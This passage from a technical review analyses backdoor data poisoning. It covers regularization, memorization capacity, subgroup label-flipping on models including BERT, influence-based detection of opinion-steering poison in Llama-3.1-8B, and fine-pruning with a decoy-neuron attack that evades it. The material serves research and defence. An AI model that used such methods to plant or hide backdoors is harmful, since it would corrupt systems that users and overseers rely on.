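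| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Support vector machine | λ = 10,000 | 32% | λ = 0.1 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Ridge | λ = 10,000 | 27% | λ = 100 | 95% |

The other MNIST and CIFAR-10 pairs gave similar results. Clean accuracy was above 90% in every setting but one, where a narrow kernel and a strong penalty together reduced it to 75%. So over a wide range of settings, the classifiers learned the backdoor poorly even though they learned the task well.

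The strong penalties gave only limited protection on CIFAR-10, where attack success rates were still between 27% and 45%. With two classes, every mistake on a triggered image counts as a success for the attacker, so even a model without a backdoor would have a rate above zero. But the ordinary error rate was below 10%, so such mistakes explain only part of the figure. The MNIST tasks were also easy, since Cinà and colleagues picked the pairs on which their models had the highest clean accuracy. On a harder task, a penalty strong enough to block the backdoor might reduce clean accuracy more.

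The learning curves are consistent with these figures. At poison fractions of 1%, 10% and 20%, the loss on triggered inputs fell faster when λ was smaller or the fraction was larger, and a flexible classifier learned the backdoor quickly even at a low fraction. The loss on clean inputs stayed almost constant for sufficiently flexible classifiers. The training set size was fixed, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the poison fraction from that of the number of poisoned samples.

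Reducing γ, which widens the kernel, also made the classifiers more robust, although λ mattered more. This looks at odds with the earlier example of a poisoned sample far from the clean data, where a larger γ made the backdoor weaker. But that example used a kernel so narrow that the poisoned sample had almost no similarity to triggered inputs. When γ is small, the kernel is approximately

$$e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}\approx 1-\gamma\lVert x\rVert^2-\gamma\lVert x'\rVert^2+2\gamma\,x^{\top}x'.$$

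The last term is the similarity that a linear classifier uses, multiplied by 2γ. Making γ ten times smaller therefore has roughly the same effect as making the penalty ten times stronger. Cinà and colleagues also observe that a small γ makes the machine behave like a linear classifier. So at the small end of their range, the result for γ may largely repeat the result for λ.

### Why a penalty can block the backdoor and spare the task

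A two-feature example shows how such a region can arise. The first feature is the true class, +1 or −1. The second is the trigger, which has the value a on poisoned samples and zero on clean ones. There are n clean samples and m poisoned samples, and each poisoned sample comes from class −1 but has the label +1. If there are more clean samples than poisoned ones, ridge regression gives the first feature a positive weight however large the penalty c is, so it always classifies clean inputs correctly. Solving for both weights shows that the attack works only when

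$$c\,(n-m-ma^2)<n\,m\,a^2 .$$

With 1,350 clean samples, 150 poisoned ones and a = 1, any penalty above about 193 defeats the attack without reducing clean accuracy. Real tasks also depend on weaker features, which a strong penalty would suppress along with the trigger, so in practice clean accuracy would be somewhat lower.

The penalty works in this example because the trigger appears in fewer samples than the true feature and so has less evidence behind it, not because the poisoned samples are hard to fit. Cinà and colleagues describe backdoor samples as outliers, but 150 images with the same patch and a consistent label form a sizeable group. Their experiments show that a penalty can suppress a weak feature, which doesn't require the model to treat the poisoned samples as outliers.

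### Stronger triggers

Cinà and colleagues repeated the experiments with 6×6 patches on MNIST, 16×16 patches on CIFAR-10 and a more visible pattern on Imagenette. The learning curves became steeper, and fewer settings combined high clean accuracy with a low attack success rate.

The two-feature example behaves the same way. A 6×6 patch has four times as many pixels as a 3×3 patch, which multiplies a² by four if the pixels are equally bright. The penalty needed to defeat the attack then rises from about 193 to 1,350, and no penalty is enough once a² reaches 8.

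These comparisons strengthen the trigger in training and at test time together, but an attacker may not be able to do both. For example, an attacker can edit training images freely, but a sticker on a road sign can only be so large. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the training trigger. They proved that in regularized linear models, when the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the attack success rate first rises with the strength of the training trigger and then falls.

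The one-feature ridge example shows why. For a label of 1, the trigger's weight is a/(a² + c), which is largest when a = √c. When a is larger than that, the model can fit the poisoned sample with a smaller weight, so a test trigger of fixed strength has less effect. If the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, its effect is a²/(a² + c), which keeps rising with a. So the results of Flynn and colleagues are compatible with those of Cinà and colleagues.

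Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes. They used a 2×2 corner patch and a poison fraction of 5%, and averaged the results over 25 runs. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, because poisoned samples that are easy to separate interfere less with the main task.

They also asked which trigger directions are most dangerous. For squared error, if the trigger lies along one of the data's principal axes, its weight increases with

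$$\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau s^2},$$

where s² is the variance of the clean data along the trigger and τ is a positive constant that depends on the setting. The most effective trigger is therefore in the direction where the clean data vary least. There, as in the influence formula of Christmann and Steinwart, it is mainly the penalty that limits the trigger. This supports part of the overfitting hypothesis, namely that regularization restrains the influence of samples with unusual inputs. But Flynn and colleagues were not repeating the experiments of Cinà and colleagues, and no independent replication of those seems to have appeared.

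### Do models become more complex when they learn a backdoor?

Cinà and colleagues explain the robust region by saying that a simple classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor, which a strong penalty prevents. To test this, they followed the weights of the convex classifiers as β went from 0 to 1. They recorded the length of the weight vector and how far its direction had turned from that of the clean classifier:

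$$\rho=\lVert w_\beta\rVert,\qquad \nu=\frac12\left(1-\frac{w_0^{\top}w_\beta}{\lVert w_0\rVert\,\lVert w_\beta\rVert}\right).$$

The direction measure ν is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, ½ when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite.

In linear classifiers, the weight vector grew longer as the model learned the backdoor. Plots of the MNIST weights showed large new values in the lower right corner, where the trigger was. A Gaussian-kernel machine with a weak penalty and a larger γ learned the backdoor without much growth. The 5-versus-2 task was another exception, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to the clean classifier already being quite complex.

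Growth of this kind is hard to avoid in a linear model. Suppose the clean classifier has a weight vector of length 3 and puts no weight on the corner pixels. If the backdoor adds weights of length 4 there without changing the others, the new length is √(3² + 4²), or 5. The added length explains why a penalty on squared weights discourages the backdoor. But a useful new feature would have the same effect, so the length doesn't show whether the model has memorized outliers or learned one more feature. The exceptions also mean that only models that start out simple need to grow more complex.

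### The most influential training images, and a mix-up in the notation

Influence functions can also rank training samples by their effect on one prediction. Cinà and colleagues displayed the seven most influential training images for a randomly chosen test image with the trigger. Many of the seven contained the trigger in a high-complexity support vector machine, but not in a low-complexity one. This suggests that the simpler model relied less on the poisoned images, although the comparison used only a handful of test images.

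The captions to these displays seem to swap the penalties. They give λ = 0.01 for the high-complexity classifier and λ = 0.001 for the low-complexity one on MNIST, and 0.1 and 0.00001 respectively on the photographs. A smaller λ is a weaker penalty, so the low-complexity classifiers should have the larger values. The text also says that for linear classifiers the robust region "equals low-regularized classifiers", which contradicts the paper's conclusion that more regularization makes models more robust. Both the sentence and the captions are unchanged in the 2024 journal version.

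The likely cause is confusion between λ and C, which equals 1/λ in this paper. On their conference poster, Cinà and colleagues label the settings with C and say that low complexity corresponds to a small C and a small γ. In the workshop paper, they say the same about λ and γ, and add that the classifier is then strongly regularized, which is true of a small C but not of a small λ. In the journal version, they correct this only for the Gaussian kernel. They also give the range of λ for linear classifiers as 0.0001 to 100, although they plot curves for values as high as 100,000. If the stated range was meant for C, nearly all the plotted values fall within it.

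On every linear classifier in the workshop paper, the backdoor's attack success rate was lower at the larger λ. This supports the paper's conclusion and contradicts the stray sentence.

Cinà and colleagues advise developers to regularize as much as they can while keeping accuracy acceptable, though other experiments contradict this advice. Developers can follow it without knowing anything about the attack, because they only need to measure clean accuracy. Using the slope to choose settings is harder, because developers need poisoned samples to calculate it and so must guess the trigger.

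### Larger networks and longer training

The simple classifiers used fixed features, either raw pixels or the outputs of AlexNet. A neural network can also adapt its features to the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a single artificial neuron and show that, at small poison fractions, this feature learning lets a weaker trigger succeed. Results for fixed features may therefore understate how easily a network learns a backdoor.

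Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50 on all ten classes of Imagenette for 10 or 50 epochs, using 70% of the images for training. The slope in the table is estimated using a small increase in β, from 0 to 0.01.

| Poison fraction | Epochs | Network | Slope | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | ResNet18 | 0.9955 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 10 | ResNet50 | 0.9965 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
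| 5% | 50 | ResNet18 | 0.9986 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| 5% | 50 | ResNet50 | 0.9992 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | ResNet18 | 0.9955 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| 15% | 10 | ResNet50 | 0.9966 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | ResNet18 | 0.9987 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| 15% | 50 | ResNet50 | 0.9992 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

ResNet50 had a higher attack success rate than ResNet18 in all four comparisons. At a poison fraction of 5%, the difference was about 30 percentage points after 10 epochs and 28 after 50, but at 15% it was only about 6. Longer training added 9 to 11 points at 5% and less than 1 at 15%. These results fit the hypothesis, but the poison fraction had a larger effect than either measure of complexity. Raising it from 5% to 15% increased ResNet18's success rate after 10 epochs by 46 points.

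It is less clear that complexity caused the difference between the networks. ResNet50 was also about 1 to 3 points more accurate on clean images. That lead is too small to account directly for a 30-point gap, but it suggests that ResNet50 had better features for telling images apart, which might also pick up a faint pattern. Both networks were pretrained and started the experiment with different learned features. A cleaner test would vary size within one family of networks and train them all from scratch. The table also gives only one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

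A similar doubt applies to the effect of training time. Fine-tuning used a small learning rate, 0.001, and clean accuracy was still rising between 10 and 50 epochs. ResNet18 may have had a low attack success rate after 10 epochs because training stopped before the model learned the backdoor, rather than because its decision function was too simple to contain one.

There is no independent measure of complexity to settle these questions. In the first version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues call measuring the complexity of deep networks an open research problem. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many existing measures are fragile. Small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance, such as a different learning rate, can reverse the trend in a measure like the path norm, which is calculated from the network's weights. A measure calculated from the weights of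 the two ResNets therefore might not show which decision function is more complex.

### The slope fails to rank the networks

In the simple classifiers, the slope ranged from less than a millionth to nearly 1, and a higher slope generally went with a higher attack success rate. In the networks, the slope was above 0.995 in every row of the table, and the small differences between rows didn't match the differences in attack success rate. After 10 epochs, ResNet18 had the same slope at both poison fractions, but its attack success rate was 41.6% at one and 88.0% at the other. At a poison fraction of 5%, ResNet18 after 50 epochs had a higher slope than ResNet50 after 10 epochs but a much lower attack success rate.

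The arctangent explains only part of the problem. Undoing it for the four networks at a fraction of 5% gives raw slopes of about −141, −182, −455 and −796, in the order of the table. These slopes are well spread out, but their order is unchanged, so they rank the networks just as badly.

For ResNet50 with a fraction of 5% and 50 epochs, the raw slope of −796 means that the loss on triggered inputs fell by about 8 as β rose from 0 to 0.01. The loss fell by about 10 over the whole range of β, so most of the fall had occurred when each poisoned sample counted for only a hundredth as much as a clean one. For ResNet18 after 10 epochs, the fall at the same point was about a fifth of the total. These figures are rough, because two other entries in the paper's table imply implausibly large falls. Still, they suggest that networks respond to poisoned samples very readily, and none of the eight networks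 resembles the most robust of the simple classifiers.

### Influence functions in deep networks

Cinà and colleagues estimated the network slopes by comparing models trained with different values of β, because the exact formula is unstable in deep networks. The formula's derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the matrix H is invertible. A convex loss with a penalty on squared weights has exactly one minimum, and the penalty makes H invertible. A deep network's loss has many minima and flat directions, and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum. A tiny change in the data can then move the network to a quite different solution, which a formula based on local curvature won't predict.

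Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, examined how large the errors are in practice, on data sets ranging from the small Iris collection to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, one of the two architectures in the backdoor experiments. Their quality depended strongly on the choice of test point and on weight decay, depth and width, which are also ways to change a model's complexity. This is a problem for a study of complexity and backdoors, because a difference in estimated influence between a small network and a large one could be an error that grows with size.

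Later studies have not fully resolved the matter. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports that Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence estimates often disagree with the result of removing a sample and retraining. It attributes much of the error to sharp curvature in the loss on validation data. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited the earlier experiments and examined the procedures researchers use to check influence estimates. *IMU* (2025) notes that other recent work defends the use of influence functions in deep networks.

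Comparing trained models, as Cinà and colleagues did, avoids the inverse of H but adds another source of error. Two runs on identical data can end with slightly different losses because of random choices during training, and dividing by a change of 0.01 in β multiplies that difference by 100. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) proposes an influence estimate that accounts for training randomness and needs only one run. In the instruction-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, it reliably detected poisoned samples that steered the model's opinions. Influence estimates can therefore help find poisoned training data for a large network, even though the backdoor learning slope failed to show which of the ResNets was easiest to poison.

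## The view that spare capacity to memorize makes backdoors possible

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, for an idealized learner, a backdoor is possible exactly when the class of models has spare capacity to memorize. Experiments with penalties and network sizes don't establish when a backdoor is possible, because they measure only how readily particular models learn particular triggers.

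### The learning problem

Ordinary inputs come from a distribution D, and a true classifier h* labels each one +1 or −1. Neither label is very rare. The learner chooses from a fixed collection of classifiers, the hypothesis class H, which contains h*. It picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set, a rule called empirical risk minimization. If several tie, it may pick any of them.

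The attacker chooses a target label t and a trigger, which must not change an input's true label. For example, a spam message is still spam after someone adds an invisible character. The attacker draws m ordinary examples whose true label is not t, adds the trigger to them, labels them t and puts them in the training set. The attacker knows D and h* but can't alter the clean samples.

Manoj and Blum count the attack as successful if it meets two conditions. First, some classifier in H must fit the whole poisoned training set without error, so that nothing looks wrong during training. Second, the learned classifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an attack success rate of at least 1 − ε, however many clean samples the learner collects.

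### Memorization capacity

A class can memorize k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, the class contains a classifier ĥ such that

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1 .$$

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. Ordinary inputs fall in these sets with probability zero, because otherwise one of the two possible labels for a set would cause errors on ordinary data, which the second condition forbids.

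In slides on the paper, Manoj and Blum give a small example in which each input is a string of three bits and the last bit is 0 in all ordinary data. The class consists of decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. Any true list h* can be extended by putting one new rule in front of it, "if the last bit is 1, answer t." The longer list makes no mistakes on ordinary data because the new rule never applies there. If the true label doesn't depend on the last bit, setting that bit to 1 is a valid trigger.

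The word "memorize" is a little misleading here, because the list has one rule for all inputs with the trigger rather than a record of each poisoned sample. The rule also covers inputs that were never in the training set.

### Two classifiers in one

For backdoors, the relevant set consists of all ordinary inputs whose true label is not t, with the trigger added to each. If the class can memorize this set, a successful attack exists. Manoj and Blum describe the idea of the proof as "learning two classifiers in one".

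Since the set is memorizable, H contains a classifier that agrees with h* on ordinary data and outputs t on all triggered inputs. This classifier makes no training errors, so a learner that minimizes training errors will return a classifier that fits every clean and poisoned sample, though it may not be this one. The clean samples are random draws from the ordinary data and the poisoned samples are random draws from the triggered inputs, so standard learning theory applies to each group separately. With enough clean samples, the returned classifier is nearly always right on ordinary inputs, and with enough poisoned samples, it nearly always outputs t on triggered ones.

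Conversely, if no trigger leads to a memorizable set, no attack can succeed. Suppose an attack did succeed, to any desired accuracy, and let X be its set of triggered inputs. If ordinary data fell in X with positive probability, labeling nearly all of X as t would cause a noticeable share of errors on ordinary data. So X must have probability zero under ordinary data. H then contains one classifier that gives X its true label and another that labels it t, and both are right on ordinary data. X is therefore memorizable, which contradicts the assumption.

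A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. A single backdoor needs a capacity of only 1.

The backdoored classifier in the proof makes no errors on the training set or on fresh ordinary data, so its generalization gap is zero.

### Linear classifiers with unused directions

The dark corner pixel in the MNIST attack is a special case of a more general construction. Suppose inputs have d coordinates but ordinary data lie in a subspace with only s dimensions. Let w* be the true weight vector, chosen within that subspace, and let ordinary scores lie between −B and B. The attacker picks a direction v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the subspace, and the trigger adds ηv to an input. Now consider the weights

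$$\hat w = w^* + t\,\frac{2B}{\eta}\,v .$$

An ordinary input has no component along v, so its score doesn't change. A triggered input's score changes by 2Bt. For t = +1, the new score lies between B and 3B, so the classifier always outputs +1.

There are d − s perpendicular directions of this kind, and each can hold its own backdoor, so the memorization capacity is at least d − s. If 100 of the 784 pixels were dark in every ordinary MNIST image, a linear classifier could hold at least 100 backdoors.

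The length η of the trigger doesn't matter in this construction, because a larger weight makes up for a fainter trigger. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly shows that an arbitrarily small trigger can work when clean data lie in a subspace.

Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction also works with high probability when d is at least on the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the distance between ordinary inputs and the decision boundary. Extra dimensions therefore help the attacker in this setting.

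Limiting the size of the weights can remove this spare capacity. Suppose the learner requires every training sample to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and allows only weight vectors of length 1/γ or less, which is just enough for the clean task. Suppose also that the trigger has length at most γ. To fit both clean and poisoned samples, the learner needs the trigger to raise some input's score from −1 or less to +1 or more, a change of at least 2. But under these limits, the trigger can change a score by at most 1. Given enough samples of both kinds, the learner therefore can't fit the poisoned training set, and the remaining errors are a warning. This agrees with Cinà and colleagues' finding that strong penalties block backdoors in linear classifiers. The protection depends on a limit to the trigger's length, as in the one-sample attack of Peinemann and colleagues.

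### Complex classes can be safe and simple ones exposed

The usual measure of complexity in this kind of theory is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Memorization capacity never exceeds the VC dimension. If we take one input from each of the k memorizable sets, the class can label these k inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least k.

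The capacity can be much smaller, though. It is trivially zero for a class that contains only one constant classifier. Manoj and Blum prove that it is also zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, if ordinary data fill a convex region of full dimension and the trigger can't move inputs out of that region. The VC dimension of this class is d, which could be a million, but the capacity is zero because any other boundary would misclassify some of the ordinary data.

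A linear classifier with two inputs has only two weights. If the second input is always zero in ordinary data, those data don't constrain its weight, so the classifier's capacity is at least 1. A class with two parameters can therefore be vulnerable even when one with a million is safe. Vulnerability depends on how much freedom the data leave, which neither parameter count nor VC dimension measures.

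Sometimes the extra complexity of the class translates directly into capacity. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label switches s times over that range, and the learner's class allows up to d switches. A classifier needs two extra switches to give one isolated point a different label from its surroundings, one just before the point and one just after. The capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For example, if the task needs 1 switch and the class allows 11, the capacity is at least 5 points. But an ordinary trigger couldn't use this capacity, because it would have to turn every input into exactly the same number.

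Zero capacity is a fragile guarantee, because the definition requires the backdoored classifier to make no errors on ordinary data. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the first spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the second between −0.01 and 0.01. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the learner can choose any straight boundary through the origin. Every boundary except the true one misclassifies a thin wedge of ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero.

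A classifier that uses the sign of the sum of the two coordinates is wrong on only 0.25% of ordinary inputs, but a trigger that adds 1.01 to the second coordinate always makes it answer +1. It makes about 25 errors on 10,000 clean training samples, so once the attacker plants more than about 25 marked samples, it makes fewer training errors than the true classifier. Most attackers would accept a 0.25% loss in clean accuracy.

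The poison fraction matters in this example because the poisoned samples have to outnumber the clean samples that contradict the backdoor. Those are a fixed share of the clean data, so a larger clean data set requires more poisoned samples. When the capacity is positive, no clean sample contradicts the backdoor, and how many poisoned samples are enough doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

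### What the theorem leaves open

For a class with positive capacity, Manoj and Blum prove that a number of poisoned samples proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. This number grows with the VC dimension, which might seem to mean that complex classes are harder to poison. But it is only a sufficient number. It has to cover the worst learner that fits the data, such as one that fits each poisoned sample separately and ignores the trigger.

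A linear classifier on 784 pixels has a VC dimension of 785. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the theorem's bound is about 15,800 poisoned samples, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. In experiments by Cinà and colleagues, about 150 poisoned images were enough for a high attack success rate. Peinemann and colleagues also note that the bound can be very large. Their own proof needs one poisoned sample, because they assume a learner that prefers small weights.

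The theorem establishes whether a backdoor exists but gives little information about how hard it is to plant. It also can't be used to rank the vulnerability of two models that both have positive capacity, as most modern networks probably do. Image networks can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet with completely random labels, which suggests they have a lot of spare capacity. A larger network may have room for more backdoors at once, but each one isn't necessarily easier to plant. Manoj and Blum also note that arguments from VC dimension don't explain why neural networks generalize, so their guarantees don't automatically extend to deep learning.

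They suggest a way to stop a learner from using its spare capacity to memorize a backdoor. If the learner knows which triggers are possible, it can use a form of adversarial training that requires the classifier to give the right answer under the worst of them. A clean spam message must then still be classified as spam when the invisible character is added, but the poisoned samples containing that character are labeled as not spam. No classifier can get both right across all the training data, so the worst-case training loss stays high and reveals the attack. In trials on MNIST, this loss rose with the fraction of poisoned samples. The main weakness is that a defender rarely knows the possible triggers in advance.

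### Why learners need some capacity to memorize

Another remedy would be to choose a model with no more capacity than the task requires, but ordinary tasks may require a lot of memorization. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that on many natural data sets a learner can't get close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing rare examples, including some that turn out to be useless.

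He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird photographs, for instance, include many species, in different settings and from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the data a "long tail". Many of the rare ones have exactly one sample in the training set, and the learner often can't infer that sample's label from the rest of the data.

Memorizing the label of a lone sample helps if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, because more members will turn up later, but it is practically useless if the subpopulation is far rarer than that. One sample isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner has to memorize the useless lone samples to benefit from the useful ones.

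Feldman also calculates the cost of not doing so. For each lone sample that a model fails to fit, its expected error rises by at least

$$\tau=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is simply the average frequency of the subpopulations that did.

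His numerical example has 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these samples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

Differentially private training, which strictly limits the effect of any one sample, provides some practical evidence. Feldman cites results in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This kind of training also adds noise, so the drop in accuracy may not come entirely from the lack of memorization. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and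 text support Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

A learner can't reliably separate useful unusual samples from harmful ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, describes mislabelled samples as statistically indistinguishable, during training, from useful samples of rare subpopulations. An attacker's single poisoned sample could pass for a labelling error or for a useful rare sample.

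However, Feldman's kind of memorization differs from that of Manoj and Blum. His measure is the kind of self-influence that Sanyal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr\big[h_S(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

Here h_S is a model trained on the whole set S, and the second model is trained on S without sample i. A single poisoned sample can score high on this measure. But if 150 samples share a trigger and a label, removing one has little effect, because the model can still learn to predict its label from the other 149.

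In the ridge example with one trigger feature and a penalty of c = 0.1, removing the only poisoned sample lowers the prediction on a triggered input from 0.91 to 0, while removing one of 150 poisoned samples lowers it by less than 0.00001. A typical backdoor therefore uses spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense but involves almost no memorization in Feldman's sense.

A model can also memorize in Feldman's sense without learning a backdoor. The lookup classifier that Sanyal and colleagues describe memorizes every training label but ignores triggers on new inputs. So Feldman's argument doesn't prove that accurate models must be open to backdoors, but it does mean that developers probably can't remove the capacity to memorize without losing accuracy on rare cases.

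### Larger models and attacks on subgroups

Gupta and colleagues build on Feldman's account to argue that larger models are easier to poison. A model that treats each subpopulation separately can handle rare ones well, but an attacker who controls the labels of one subpopulation then controls the model's predictions for it. In the extreme case, the model gives each subpopulation its most common training label, so flipping more than half of a subpopulation's labels reverses the predictions for the whole subpopulation. Gupta and colleagues expect larger models to be closer to this extreme.

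They tested this with 1,626 poisoning runs on three data sets:

- Adult, a table of personal data, with logistic regression and small neural networks of various sizes
- CivilComments, a set of internet comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, with four BERT language models
- CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet101

In each run, they chose a subgroup, such as comments on a particular theme, and flipped half of its labels in the weaker attack or two thirds in the stronger one. They measured damage as the drop in accuracy on clean test samples from that subgroup.

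| Data set | Extra damage to the largest model, half of labels flipped | Extra damage to the largest model, two thirds flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 0% | 22% |

The figures compare the largest models with the smallest, averaged over subgroups, but results varied a great deal between subgroups. Under the stronger attack, DistilBERT, the largest of the language models, had lower accuracy than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 CivilComments subgroups.

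The effect of model size depended on the size of the subgroup. On a medium-sized subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the stronger attack caused 2% damage in BERT Tiny and 82% in BERT Medium. The attack did little damage to the smallest subgroups in any model, averaging about 4% on CivilComments and 9% on CelebA. It succeeded on the largest subgroups in every model, and the damage differed by only 1 or 2 percentage points between models. On CelebA, the ordering by model size was less clear for the few medium-sized subgroups.

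A simple account based on memorization doesn't easily explain why the smallest subgroups resisted poisoning, since memorization should matter most for rare samples. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models didn't generalize the flipped labels to the rest of the subgroup. A large model may well fit a few wrong labels without changing its predictions on other inputs, as in benign overfitting.

The attack in these experiments doesn't use triggers, so the results aren't yet evidence about them. Some members of the subgroup, and similar inputs outside it, have correct labels in the training data. In a demonstration on two-dimensional data, Gupta and colleagues found that such correctly labelled neighbours kept a simple model's boundary from shifting, while a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

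When a trigger never occurs in clean data, there are no neighbouring clean examples to constrain the decision boundary. A subgroup does contain ordinary data, so it isn't an irrelevant set in Manoj and Blum's terms, and a model that mislabels it makes mistakes on clean inputs. Small models might therefore resist subgroup attacks and still be easy to backdoor.

### Pruning idle neurons

If a backdoor occupies spare capacity, removing the parts of a network that clean data don't use should remove the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this on networks for recognizing faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, where the triggers were sunglasses, a noise pattern and a sticky note, respectively. They assumed that the attacker trains the network for the victim, which gives more control than poisoning the data alone.

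Gu and colleagues found that triggered inputs activate neurons that are idle on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues confirmed this for face and speech recognition. Their defence runs clean data through the network, measures how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, and removes the least active ones first. It stops when accuracy on clean data has fallen by more than 4%.

Removing the first neurons affected neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor. The attack success rate fell sharply once about 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer had been removed. By the end, it had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign rate is harder to reduce because any misclassification counts as a successful attack.

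These results support the idea that the backdoors used idle neurons. But Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that doesn't rely on them. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, and trains what remains on poisoned data. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who removes idle neurons will take out the decoys first and leave the backdoor in place.

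Pruning failed against this attack. In the face-recognition network, the backdoor survived until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, matching the earlier level of protection reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, clean and triggered inputs now activated the same small group of neurons, between 3% and 15% of the layer. A backdoor can share neurons with the ordinary task because the network can respond to how strongly a neuron fires as well as to which neurons fire.

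Idle neurons are therefore a poor measure of spare capacity. Even after the attacker had removed most of the layer, the remaining neurons could do the ordinary task and hold the backdoor. This contradicts the idea that backdoors are stored in unused parts of a network, but is compatible with Manoj and Blum's theory, which is about the functions a network can represent, not where it stores them.

Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which trains the network a little more on clean data, and fine-pruning, which prunes the network first and then fine-tunes it. The table gives attack success rates.

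| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning alone often leaves an ordinary backdoor in place, because clean data don't activate its neurons and training therefore tends to leave them unchanged. Pruning removes those neurons. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into neurons that clean data do activate, fine-tuning can change them. Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for traffic signs.

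Liu and colleagues warned that they couldn't guarantee the defence would work against an attacker who prepares the network so that fine-tuning preserves the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 attacks and 32 defences, including fine-pruning and several later pruning methods. It describes the field as an arms race in which new attacks quickly get around defences by breaking their assumptions.

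## The view that a backdoor is an easily learned feature, not an overfitted outlier

Manoj and Blum's theorem gives the condition under which a class of models can learn a backdoor, but it doesn't explain why training so reliably produces one. A simple explanation is that relying on the trigger reduces a model's mistakes on its training data, because in most attacks every training sample that carries the trigger has the attacker's label.

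On this view, the backdoored model has generalized correctly from the wrong data. The developer wants a model for the clean source, but the training set comes from a mixture in which a share ρ of the samples carry the trigger. Suppose we test the model on new samples from that mixture and count the attacker's label as correct for the triggered ones. Its error rate is then

$$E_{\text{mix}}=(1-\rho)\,E_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

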